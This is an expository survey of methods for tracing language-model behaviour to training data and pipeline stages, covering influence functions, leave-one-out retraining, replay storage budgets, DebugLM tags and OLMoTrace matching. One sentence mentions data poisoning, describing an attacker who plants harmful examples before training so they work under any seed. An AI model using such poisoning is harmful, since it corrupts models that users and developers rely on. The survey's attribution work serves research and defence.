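# Tracing Model Behaviour to Training Data and Pipeline Stages: Coarse and Fine Methods

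## What is traced, to what, and what counts as a cause

Training data attribution means estimating how much each part of a model's training data contributed to a given behaviour. A language model may answer that the Moon is 3,475 kilometres across, repeat a slur, or agree with whatever its user claims. The source might be a particular web page, a whole dataset, a late round of training, or a filter that let the wrong pages through. Developers want to find the source so they can repair the model. Authors may want to use it to claim payment, and an auditor may want to use it to assign blame.

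Coarse methods relate training inputs to the resulting model's behaviour without examining what happens during training. Fine methods follow the learning process, which requires access to the training run and much more computing and storage.

The ideas behind these methods are older than the models they are now applied to. Statisticians had the influence function by the 1970s. It is the rate at which a result changes as the weight of one data point changes slightly, and it came from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot ruin. Deleting a point and refitting goes back at least to Cook and Weisberg in 1982, who called it case deletion diagnostics, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). Database researchers separately developed lineage, which records the input rows that a query result came from. According to *A Survey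 of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Koh and Liang brought influence functions into deep learning in 2017, and most current methods date from after that.

### A training run and the pipeline around it

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, plus a fixed procedure for computing with them. Training sets the weights. The model receives an example, usually a stretch of text, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The loss measures how poor these predictions are, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

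For each weight, the gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. An update moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, typically after averaging the gradients over a batch of examples. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, work with a common one, in which step k has two parts:

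v(k+1) = μ·v(k) + G(k) + λ·θ(k)

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η(k)·v(k+1)

Here θ stands for the weights, G for the average gradient over the batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The λ term, weight decay, shrinks the weights slightly towards zero. v accumulates past gradients, and μ is the fraction of v kept at each step. With μ at 0.9, about a third of an example's original contribution to v remains ten steps later. An example therefore keeps affecting the model after its own step, and a method that accounts only for that step will miss some of its effect. Adam, an optimizer widely used for language models, keeps two similar running averages.

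A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training, sometimes with the optimizer's state. The training run also depends on chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random.

The training pipeline begins with developers collecting text, filtering out what they do not want, and transforming the rest by cleaning it, removing copies, rewriting it or mixing sources in chosen proportions. Pretraining on this text takes up most of the run. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset, often questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data by making many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A grader scores them, and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely.

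A training stage is a block of training with its own data or objective. Zhang and colleagues define a stage formally as a set of update steps. Data collection and filtering make no updates, so they are not stages under this definition. Tracing a behaviour to a faulty filter requires provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from and which operations changed it.

### The three choices in a trace

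Deng and colleagues break attribution into three questions: what to attribute, what to attribute it to, and how. Two traces that differ on any of these can produce different results without either being wrong.

Researchers must express a behaviour as a number before they can trace it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call the rule for doing so a measurement function, which takes the trained model's weights and returns a single value. For a language model, this value is most often the loss on one text, such as the answer "3,475 kilometres" after a question about the Moon. Some researchers instead use a margin, which measures how much higher the right answer scores than the alternatives.

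Loss is convenient because it has a gradient, but it responds to wording as well as meaning. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that states the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model would have answered "3,475,000 meters" without a certain document, the loss on the original wording could change a great deal, and a loss-based measure would then mark the document as influential even though the claim is the same. The paper proposes comparing what the models trained with and without the document assert. The document then counts if the answer would have become "At least 3,000 kilometers", which no longer supports the original figure, but not if only the units would have changed. However, this all-or-nothing comparison has no gradient.

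The loss on a single test text is an even poorer measure of traits such as sycophancy or refusal, since no one text represents the whole trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces that loss with a concept vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait, and attributes activity along that direction to training examples. The trace then depends less on the wording of one prompt, but it is only as accurate as the vector. If the direction captures politeness as well as sycophancy, the method will also pick out training examples that contribute to politeness.

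The second choice is the unit of attribution, or what receives the credit or blame. The first five rows below follow the levels Deng and colleagues find in the literature, and the last two come from the wider pipeline.

| Unit | What receives the credit or blame |
|---|---|
| Token | One word or word fragment inside a training text |
| Concept | A key phrase, section or passage that carries an idea |
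| Example | One training text, or one question with its answer |
| Group | A chosen set of examples |
| Source | A whole dataset or domain, such as code or news |
| Training stage | A block of updates, such as fine-tuning |
| Preparation step | A filter, a rewriting rule, a removal of copies |

Most published work attributes behaviour to single training examples. This unit can be ambiguous when the same text appears twice in training. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that when a model helps to generate its own training data, the proper unit is an occurrence, meaning one piece of data at one moment, because the same content has different effects early and late in training, as the model has changed in between.

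Tracing a behaviour to units larger than its actual cause limits how precise the trace can be. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) scored whole training steps in a reinforcement learning run, then checked how many of the rollouts in the selected steps carried the behaviour under study. Within the part of the run where training took place, even the best possible ranking of steps would have reached a precision of only 0.55 to 0.58, against 0.43 to 0.47 for chance, because the same step contained rollouts with and without the behaviour. Every method tested, including random choice, came within about 0.03 of its base rate. The scores identified the steps that had trained the model but could not separate the rollouts within them.

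The remaining choice is how to measure influence. The simplest measure is the counterfactual effect, the difference between the observed behaviour and the behaviour there would have been without the unit. When the unit is a single example, this is called the leave-one-out effect. The influence function instead measures the rate at which the behaviour changes when an example's weight is reduced slightly. A third approach is to average an example's contribution over many subsets of the data. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) does this with Shapley values, which come from game theory. By the usual convention, a positive score means that the example reinforces the behaviour, and a negative score means that it works against it.

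These measures can disagree even when neither is in error. An influence function measures the rate at which the model's output changes as an example's weight moves slightly from its full value, whereas removal reduces that weight to zero. If the output does not change linearly between those two points, the influence function predicts the effect of removal poorly. Ilyas and Engstrom express the requirement as smoothness, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the output. They note that many standard training routines fail this requirement, although a modified version can often meet it.

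### Two senses of "fine"

A "fine-grained" attribution method can mean one that traces behaviour to small units of training data, down to a sentence or a token, or one that closely follows the learning process. These properties vary independently, and treating them as the same causes much confusion about how much compute a method needs and what evidence it provides.

Tracing methods fall into roughly three levels according to how closely they follow the training process. An input-output method relates data to behaviour without using the gradients or intermediate states of training. A single-checkpoint method estimates influence from gradients at one saved state, usually the final one. A trajectory method follows an effect through the successive updates of the actual training run.

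Leave-one-out retraining traces behaviour to single training examples without looking inside the training process. The model is trained on the full dataset, then retrained once without each example, and the finished models are compared. The method doesn't require inspecting gradients and works for any kind of model. For n examples it takes n + 1 training runs, so a modest set of 50,000 examples needs 50,001. Random variation between runs increases the number needed. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* reports that estimating one example's effect to within σ takes on the order of 1/σ² models, so halving the uncertainty quadruples the number of models needed.

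The stage score of Zhang and colleagues estimates how the final model would have behaved if the updates of a whole stage, perhaps thousands of them, had not occurred. To estimate this without retraining, they take the change that each update in the stage made to the weights and to the optimizer's memory. They carry that change forward through every later update, using the curvature of the loss at each step, and add up the resulting changes at the end. Few methods follow training more closely, but the result is a single score for the whole stage, which cannot be broken down by document.

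Other methods use the remaining pairings. Retraining without an entire data source uses a large unit and treats training as a closed box. Unrolled differentiation uses a small unit and follows the whole training run, differentiating the final model weights with respect to the weight given to one example, through every update. A developer who needs to know only whether fine-tuning introduced a fault may not need the small unit, but could still have good reason to follow the run closely if retraining is infeasible.

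### This model, or models like it

Training twice on the same data usually gives two different models. The question "What would have happened without this example?" can therefore refer to the model at hand, with its own random initialization and data order, or to a new model trained without the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) draws a similar distinction between claims that one event caused another and general claims such as "smoking causes cancer".

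Ilyas and Engstrom make the difference exact by splitting the error of a prediction. Let f be the behaviour of a model trained on some altered dataset, f̂ the prediction of an attribution method, and E the average over training randomness. Then

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The first term on the right is reducible error, which a better method can shrink to zero. The last term is the variance of the retrained models' scores. It does not contain f̂, so no method can reduce it. Suppose that without a certain document, half of all retrained models would give a harmful answer (score 1) and half would not (score 0). The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 for every retrained model.

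Their solution is single-model attribution, which changes the question by keeping the random seed and data order fixed and giving the removed example zero weight in the loss. The same alteration then always produces the same model, so the irreducible term vanishes and one can in principle predict the outcome perfectly. In practice, making training deterministic takes some care, since Deng and colleagues list even the limited precision of floating-point arithmetic among the sources of randomness.

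An inquiry into harm done by a deployed system calls for single-model attribution because it concerns that particular system. A decision about whether to license a dataset for the next model concerns the average effect across training seeds, because nobody yet knows which seed that model will use. The average also matters in a poisoning attack, because the attacker plants harmful examples before training begins and needs them to work under whatever seed is used. Averaging good single-model results over many seeds gives the average effect, but requires many training runs.

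The average effect of removing an example, though, can miss a change in how much retrained models vary. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat training as drawing one sample from a distribution of possible models, and ask how removing an example changes the whole distribution. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions vary widely. A ranking by average effect would have put the neighbour low on the list, even though it kept the outcome predictable. They found handwritten-digit images with the same property, and retraining confirmed the predicted change in spread.

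Reinforcement learning adds another distinction, because an altered model would have generated different training data later. Rege illustrates this with a learner that chooses between two levers. The learner starts at even odds, pulls the first lever and wins. Rege's update rule, with a learning rate of 0.5, then raises its probability of pulling that lever again from 0.50 to 0.73. There are two ways to continue if this first update is removed. One is to train the altered learner on the original record of round two, which Rege calls replay. The other is to let the altered learner, still at even odds, choose for itself in round two and learn from the result. The two procedures are equivalent when the dataset is fixed, but not here, and Rege proves that replay results do not in general determine the effect with fresh data. He also constructs a case in which the two effects have opposite signs,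 so the same experience appears helpful under one procedure and harmful under the other.

### Text that supports an answer, and text that caused it

A reader who asks where an answer came from may want a source that supports it rather than the training data that caused it. Worledge and colleagues call finding such a source corroborative attribution, and they call the causal kind contributive attribution. A source corroborates an answer if it contains the same words, a valid paraphrase, or a statement from which the answer follows. It need not have been in the training data, and it would corroborate the same answer from a different model equally well. A contributive source must come from the training data, and is judged by how the model would have differed without it. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between tracing an output to training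 data and checking it against external data.

When a model states the Moon's diameter, an astronomy page published after the model was trained can corroborate the figure but cannot have caused the reply. A training page of questions and short numerical answers might have helped cause the reply by teaching the model to answer in that form, even if the page doesn't mention the Moon.

The training passages that state a fact can differ from those that most influence a model's answer about it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a search through more than 160 billion tokens of pretraining text for the examples behind factual answers of a model with 8 billion weights. The researchers' gradient-based method was best at finding examples that influenced the predictions. BM25, a search technique that ranks passages by the words they share with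 a query, without using the model, was still better at finding passages that state the fact. Influential examples and fact-stating passages aligned more closely as model size and training data grew, so the gap may matter less for the largest models. Until someone shows that it closes, a list of passages that state a fact is weak evidence of what caused the model's answer.

Both kinds of link can hold at once, and some tasks need both. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a model may have memorized a training text if the text both matches the output exactly and was highly influential in producing it. For a legal document drafted by a model, they would want corroboration to check the document against local law and contribution to see which training documents it borrowed from.

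### Two identical documents

A passage in the training data can also state a fact and make no measurable difference, because another passage states the same fact. Suppose two identical pages, A and B, are the only ones in a training set that state a certain fact, and one copy is enough for the model to learn it. The model scores 1 if it gives the fact when asked and 0 if it does not.

In this example, pages A and B both contain the fact that the model is tested on. The model scores 1 if it is trained on either page or both, and 0 if it is trained on neither. The leave-one-out effect of each page is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, while the effect of removing both is 1 − 0 = 1. If a cause must have a nonzero leave-one-out effect, neither page counts as a cause of the model learning the fact.

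Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove the general version. They divide the data into sets of interchangeable points and assume that a single point is enough to cover its set. If every set has at least two members, every point has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a small demonstration with a neural network that learns to separate clusters of points. Removing one point from any cluster with several members leaves the decision boundary unchanged, and only a point alone in its cluster receives a nonzero value. Leave-one-out scores therefore give more weight to unusual points than to the material a dataset repeats most.

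In practice, each copy updates the weights, so removing a second copy may slightly lower the probability of the right answer without changing the model's answer. A measure based on loss would detect that change, but one based on what the model asserts would not. Bai and Zhi treat their all-or-nothing assumption as an idealization, and in their experiments its consequences fade gradually as the points in a set become less alike. Near-copies and paraphrases, which are common in any large collection of web text, are therefore likely to show the same effect more weakly.

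The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory is the best-known account of causes as difference-makers, called cases with two sufficient causes symmetrical overdetermination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he set them aside because people have no clear judgement about them. Such cases are hard to set aside in attribution, because training data is normally redundant.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, consider an election won by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, so the simple test finds no cause of the victory. They count something as a cause if it would have been decisive under some change of circumstances, and set its degree of responsibility at 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make it decisive. Five voters must switch before one vote decides the election, so each voter gets 1/6. Page A becomes decisive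 once page B is removed, and vice versa, so each page gets 1/2. Shapley values also give each page 1/2, but the two methods agree only on how to share credit. Retraining can test whether the pair has an effect of 1, but no experiment on the model could show that half is the right figure for each page.

A leave-one-out effect measures whether an example was necessary, given everything else in the dataset, not whether it would have been sufficient. A document can therefore have an effect of zero and still have taught the model something. A developer who deletes one copy of a harmful text and sees no change has learned little about that text. The direct remedy is to remove all the copies together and measure their effect as a group. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes more generally that the influence of a related group is often greater than the sum of its members' separate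 influences. But someone has to decide which texts belong in the group, and the boundary is not obvious when a thousand pages paraphrase the same fact.

The order of events also matters. If page A enters training at step 1,000, page B enters at step 9,000, and the model keeps what it learns, the loss on A is high when it arrives and the update shifts the weights noticeably. By the time B arrives, the model already predicts the text well, so the gradient is small. On any ordinary understanding, the model learned the text from A, yet both leave-one-out effects are still zero, because the model would have learned it from B if A had been absent. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case with the same structure, in which two children throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone breaks it, and Billy's, just behind, would have broken it otherwise. They assign Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy none, but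 only after adding a variable to their causal model for whose stone hit. The corresponding information for a training run is the order of the data and the loss on each copy when it arrived, which neither the dataset nor the finished model contains.

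## Records, access and storage each method needs

The order of the training examples, the model's loss on each one when it was used, the random seeds and the optimizer state are all lost unless somebody records them during training. Which questions anyone can answer later therefore depends on what the developer keeps and releases, and to a large extent on the size of the files.

### Five levels of access

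At the lowest level of access, a user can only send prompts and read the answers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) places OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Opus, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok at this level. The user can vary the prompt and compare the answers with public text, but cannot compute a gradient or look up what the training data contained.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute the gradient for an answer and compare it with the gradient for any text they supply. But weights do not by default link back to training data, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026). A high score for a web page means that training on it would have pushed the model towards the answer, but the page may never have been in the training set.

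A published corpus removes that doubt. If the developer also publishes the training recipe, a group with enough computing power can retrain the model without a chosen source. Many input-output methods need this much access, including leave-one-out retraining, which requires the whole dataset and the means to train again.

Checkpoints saved at several points in training show roughly when a behaviour appeared. The full log also records the batch order, seeds, learning rates and optimizer states. A developer can use it to repeat the original run with one example's weight set to zero, as single-model attribution requires.

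| Access | What it adds to tracing | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Comparing answers with public text | GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok |
| Weights | Scoring candidate texts, without knowing whether the model trained on them | Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM |
| Weights and corpus | Searching and scoring the real training data; retraining a similar model without a source | Apertus, Marin |
| Several checkpoints | Dating a behaviour to an interval or stage; approximate trajectory methods | OLMo, Pythia |
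| Full log | Replaying the original run with an example removed | Open-1B |

Access can differ between the stages of one model. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson*, a paper on the open-source attribution library of that name, that the public has only final checkpoints for Llama and Qwen. Outside investigators can therefore use trajectory methods on these models only for fine-tuning they have run themselves. A company that fine-tunes Qwen can have a full log of its own stage but only the weights from earlier stages.

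### A storage budget for a billion weights

Suppose a model has one billion weights. A gradient holds one number per weight, so it takes 2 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number. The weights and Adam's two running averages for each weight take 12 GB at 32 bits (4 bytes) per number.

| What the developer keeps | Size of one | How many | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 2 GB | 1,000,000 | 2 PB |
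| Gradient projected to 16,384 numbers | 33 KB | 1,000,000 | 33 GB |
| Adam state at every step | 12 GB | 10,000 | 120 TB |
| Adam state at every hundredth step | 12 GB | 100 | 1.2 TB |
| Adam states for logarithmic replay | 12 GB | about 14 | 170 GB |

Random projection accounts for the drop from 2 PB to 33 GB. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. Many attribution methods compare gradients by their inner product (multiply matching entries, then add). Projection approximately preserves this product, according to EleutherAI's *Gradient Preprocessing*, part of the Bergson documentation, but the comparison gets rougher as the list gets shorter.

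Gradient storage can sometimes be reduced without losing accuracy. In a linear layer, the gradient for a text is a matrix formed by summing one term per token. Each term is the outer product of the layer's input at that token and the gradient at its output. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that can store these vectors and rebuild the full matrix exactly. For T tokens and a layer with N inputs and M outputs, the vectors contain T(N + M) numbers and the matrix contains N·M. If the layer has 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, a text of 128 tokens takes 524,288 numbers instead of about 4.2 million, but at 1,024 tokens the vectors take as much space as the matrix.

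*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses gradients further, with some loss. It treats a projected gradient as a matrix, say 128 by 128, and stores one column and one row whose product approximates it, which takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384. On OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, this version captured only 31 to 39 per cent of the gradients' energy (the sum of their squared entries). Using part of the saved space for a larger projection more than made up for the loss on that model.

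### Saving states or recomputing them

Some trajectory methods work backwards through the run, from the last update to the first, and need the model's state at each update. Saving every state is usually impractical, but if training is deterministic, a program can restart from a saved state and recompute the ones that followed. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which saving every other state and recomputing the rest halves the storage but requires rerunning half the training steps.

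The REPLAY algorithm splits the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then keeps splitting the last segment in the same way until it holds a few consecutive states. It works through these states, deletes them and moves back to the previous segment. For a run of T steps, the number of stored states grows as k·log_k(T), and the algorithm takes about T·log_k(T) extra steps.

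With k = 2 and T = 10,000, it takes about 14 halvings to reach a single step. Each halving adds one saved state, which accounts for the 170 GB in the budget. The extra work is roughly 130,000 steps, equivalent to thirteen more training runs. With k = 10, there are only four levels of splitting, so the method needs about 40 saved states (480 GB) and 40,000 extra steps.

Quirke and colleagues add a scheme whose computing grows in proportion to T, while its disk and memory use grow as the square root of T. In the example, the program saves every hundredth state, then reruns each stretch of 100 steps once, working backwards from the last stretch. This adds about 10,000 steps, equivalent to one extra training run. The saved states take 1.2 TB, and the stretch being rerun needs room for up to 100 more states. For a run of this size, the square-root scheme looks better because a few terabytes of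 disk cost far less than twelve training runs. The logarithmic scheme makes sense when the model is so large that even √T states will not fit.

Neither count includes the computation needed to differentiate through each update. The project page for EleutherAI's *Bergson* library puts the total compute for MAGIC, the library's most exact method, at that of three to five training runs.

Both schemes work only if a rerun reaches the same state, which a fixed seed does not guarantee. Computers round after every addition, so how numbers are grouped can change their sum. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the grouping varies. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports runs with the same base model and seed that still ended with different weights, because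 the seed does not control the grouping.

For Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of additions in every sum, so that any training step gives the same bits on a laptop as on the original cluster. They published a checkpoint for every 100 of the 80,957 steps and a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's state, for every step. A program can regenerate the order of the data from the seed and the list of source files, so it needs no separate file. With 16-bit weights and 32-bit running averages, each checkpoint takes about 16 GB and the whole set about 13 TB.

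The larger burden was time. Training ran about five times slower than an optimized conventional version, and hashing added another six seconds to a step that typically took 28. Much of the extra time was needed to make results agree across different kinds of hardware. A developer who expects to replay the run on the original machines can instead use the deterministic mode that most training software offers.

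### Keeping gradients or scoring them as they pass

A single-checkpoint method needs no saved states from the run, but it needs a gradient for every training example. An investigator can compute the gradients once and keep them in a gradient store, or compute each one, score it against a question prepared beforehand, and discard it.

Li and colleagues computed gradients for 2.2 million fine-tuning examples of OLMo-3-7B, which took about 68 hours on one H200 GPU. They stored the gradients in 1,639 GiB, and reading them back to score 1,000 questions took 13 minutes. Storing the gradients therefore saves time from the second batch of questions onward, since each new batch would otherwise need another pass of about 68 hours. A compressed version of the store took up 81 GiB and reduced the 13 minutes to 36 seconds, with slightly lower accuracy.

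Streaming is the better choice when the investigator knows all the questions in advance or cannot fit the gradients on disk. Quirke and colleagues point out that it handles a training set of any size with little storage, and can use full gradients where a store would have to compress them. Stored gradients are also specific to one checkpoint, so keeping them doesn't help someone who asks the same question about every new checkpoint.

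Recomputing full gradients can give more accurate results than using stored projected gradients, but it takes longer. Li and colleagues compared a 575 GiB store of projected gradients with EK-FAC, an influence method that recomputes full gradients for each batch of questions. They used GPT-2, with 124 million weights and about 233,000 training sequences. Answering 487 questions took 211 seconds with the store and 20 hours with EK-FAC, but EK-FAC's scores predicted the behaviour of retrained models better, with a rank correlation of 0.39 against 0.31.

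The method also determines how large a model fits on a given machine. Using Bergson on a node with eight A100 GPUs, Quirke and colleagues ran plain gradient comparison on a model with 72 billion weights, but ran EK-FAC only on models with up to 14 billion. That limit is partly due to software. Liu and colleagues, who projected the gradients first, ran both kinds of method on a model with 110 billion weights using four H200 GPUs. EleutherAI's *Numerical Stability* reports that building a store from 500 documents with a 160-million-weight model took 31 seconds on one A100. At that rate, a million documents would take about 17 hours.

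### Preparing a run for later tracing

Training already computes gradients, so a developer can save them as it runs. Quirke and colleagues estimate that doing so with their library slows training by 17 per cent. Liu and colleagues' library attaches to existing training programs without changes to their code. The saved gradients come from the weights at each step, which suits trajectory methods. When fine-tuning, a developer can also leave the original weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The gradients then cover only the adapter and are orders of magnitude smaller.

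Replay needs much smaller records. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) stores 32 bytes for each microbatch, the part of a batch that the GPU processes at one time. These hold the random seed, learning rate, step number and a tag for the examples used, and a separate file lists the examples. At eight microbatches per step, the 32-byte records for 10,000 steps take up 2.6 MB. Using these records and a suitable checkpoint, Abdullah X replayed a training run without a random 5 per cent of its examples. All 2,775,208,960 numbers in the resulting model matched those from a separate reference run.

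Exact replay can take a lot of compute because it must start before the first removed example. If 99 examples are scattered at random over 10,000 steps, the first falls on average around step 100, and the program has to repeat nearly the whole training run. Checkpoints save the most compute when the suspect data appeared late in training and close together.

### A model trained to name its sources

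Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, build the record into the model. They give each dataset a tag, a single new token, and train on every example both as an ordinary prompt and answer and with a debug token before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus a weighted loss on the tagged form. After training, the model answers normally and outputs a tag as well only if a developer adds the debug token.

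The researchers tested two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3 and Qwen-3, on five datasets. They used four for instruction tuning, covering invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions and unsafe requests. They used the fifth, WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, in a reinforcement learning stage. The models gave the correct dataset tag for about 96 per cent of held-out questions. Accuracy was lowest on the misconceptions dataset, at 85 per cent for Llama-3 and 90 per cent for Qwen-3.

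A correct tag shows that the question and answer resemble one tagged dataset more than the others, but not that the dataset caused the answer. Mo and colleagues also trained a separate classifier with 1 billion weights to guess the dataset, and it scored about 98 per cent, although it had played no part in producing the answers. Qwen answered 77.1 per cent of the WMDP questions correctly before the tagged training and 78.2 per cent after it, so most of those correct answers probably owed little to the WMDP dataset, even though Qwen attached the WMDP tag every time.

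The researchers argue that the tags reflect more than style, because tracing still worked when they turned free-form questions into multiple choice and the model replied with a single letter. But the question itself still revealed the topic. They also tested answers that combined two sources and reported over 99 per cent success. For each of these questions, they drew ten samples and counted a success if both correct tags appeared anywhere among them, with no penalty for wrong tags.

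DebugLM is still an easy way to choose which dataset to investigate first, and a developer could then test whether that dataset is responsible by retraining without it. The tags must be in place before training, and someone who fine-tunes the model later could teach it to give false tags. Mo and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources.

### What a later investigator cannot recover

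Some missing records can be rebuilt. Ai2, the research institute behind OLMo, released the DataDecide models with checkpoints but no training settings. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reconstructed the settings from Ai2's scripts and could check the seed before any training by comparing starting weights. Every other seed tried matched only the normalization weights, which all start at one whatever the seed.

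The exact path of the training run is harder to recover. X concludes that exact replay is generally impossible to guarantee if the developer did not keep the batch plan, the random seeds and suitable checkpoints. An investigator can retrain on the same data, but the new model can only help estimate an example's average effect, not its effect on the deployed model.

Reinforcement learning and filtering can leave even fewer records. In reinforcement learning, the model generates each rollout with its current weights, which the next update overwrites. If the developer keeps neither the rollouts nor the means to restore those weights, nobody can regenerate that training data. Similarly, if a filter deletes pages without logging them, nobody can identify them from the finished corpus, which contains only the pages that passed.

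## Matching outputs to training text

A developer who still has the training corpus can search it for text that resembles the model's answer. This kind of tracing takes the least computation because it needs no gradients, checkpoints or retraining. The strictest searches match the same words in the same order, while looser ones match shared keywords or similar meaning in different words.

### Exact matching with OLMoTrace

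*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches the data from every stage of training, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all of that for each answer would take too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. This lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are then next to each other, like words with the same beginning in a dictionary. A program can find them by repeatedly halving the section it has to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries.

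For each token in the answer, the tool needs the longest match that starts there. It looks up the whole remainder of the answer at once. The corpus almost never contains it, but the search ends at the place in the list where it would belong, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest possible opening with it. One lookup per token is therefore enough, and the lookups can run in parallel. The full procedure has five steps:

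1. Find every span of the answer that occurs in the corpus, leaving out spans that lie inside longer ones. A span cannot run past a full stop or line break, or start or end partway through a word.
2. Keep the most distinctive spans, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. The tool multiplies together the corpus frequencies of a span's tokens and keeps the spans with the lowest products. Three tokens that each make up one in 100,000 of the corpus (10⁻¹⁵) beat five that each make up one in 100 (10⁻¹⁰).
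3. Retrieve up to ten passages for each span, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by the words they share with the prompt and answer.

On 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine without a GPU. GPT-4o rated 63 per cent of the top-ranked documents as relevant, so the first result is often only loosely related to the answer. In one comparison, choosing the longest spans in step 2 lowered the share of relevant top-ranked documents from 64 to 57 per cent.

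Exact matching works poorly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, where every new name interrupts the match. On snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable, OLMoTrace did better than a competing method. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than that method on mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the true source. The renamed variables split these snippets into short fragments that many files shared, which made the source harder to identify even though a longer snippet normally makes this easier.

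### Keyword and embedding search

Keyword search ignores word order. BM25, the usual method and the one OLMoTrace uses in its last step, scores a document d for a query q as

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) · f·(k + 1) / (f + k·(1 − b + b·ℓ))

The sum runs over the words w in the query. IDF(w) is larger for words that few documents contain, f is the number of times w occurs in d, and ℓ is the document's length divided by the average length. The constants k and b are often set near 1.2 and 0.75. With these values, one occurrence of a word in a document of average length counts as 1 and ten occurrences count as 1.96, so repeating a word adds little to the document's score.

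BM25 suits factual questions because it gives rare words more weight, and names are rare words. *DATE-LM* (2025) hid ten supporting examples for each question among 5,000 irrelevant ones. BM25 put 78 per cent of the supporting examples in its top 50 in the Pythia-1B test and 86 per cent in the Llama-3.2-1B test. The best method that used the model's gradients or internal activity reached 23 and 45 per cent.

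Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as the constant value that a made-up function returns. BM25, a keyword search method, found every document that stated the relevant fact. It still found 96 per cent of them on average after the researchers added an equal number of distractors, which copied the form of the test questions but described an irrelevant function. The task was easy for BM25 because the function names were unique.

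Embedding search uses a separate model to turn each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. It can find a paraphrase that shares no rare words with the answer, but this has not clearly helped on real facts. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) searched 365 million pretraining passages. BM25 placed a passage stating the relevant fact in its top ten for 85 per cent of questions, and an embedding model did so for 83 per cent.

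### FakeWiki and its invented articles

Many web pages state the same real fact, so it is hard to tell which one a model learned it from. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, avoid this problem with FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist. Language models wrote the articles, and the researchers discarded near-copies and any title that a model judged to be real. They then further trained nine open-weight models, each with 1 to 8 billion weights, on the articles and rewritten versions of them. Finally, they asked the models five short questions about each article, none of which had been in the training text.

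The rewritten versions test what a search method responds to. A paraphrase keeps the facts but changes the wording. A "retro-generated" article contains the answers but is about an unrelated subject, so matching by topic doesn't help. An "anti-document" keeps the subject, the name and most of the wording, but lacks the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that only detects topic will rank an anti-document as highly as the real source.

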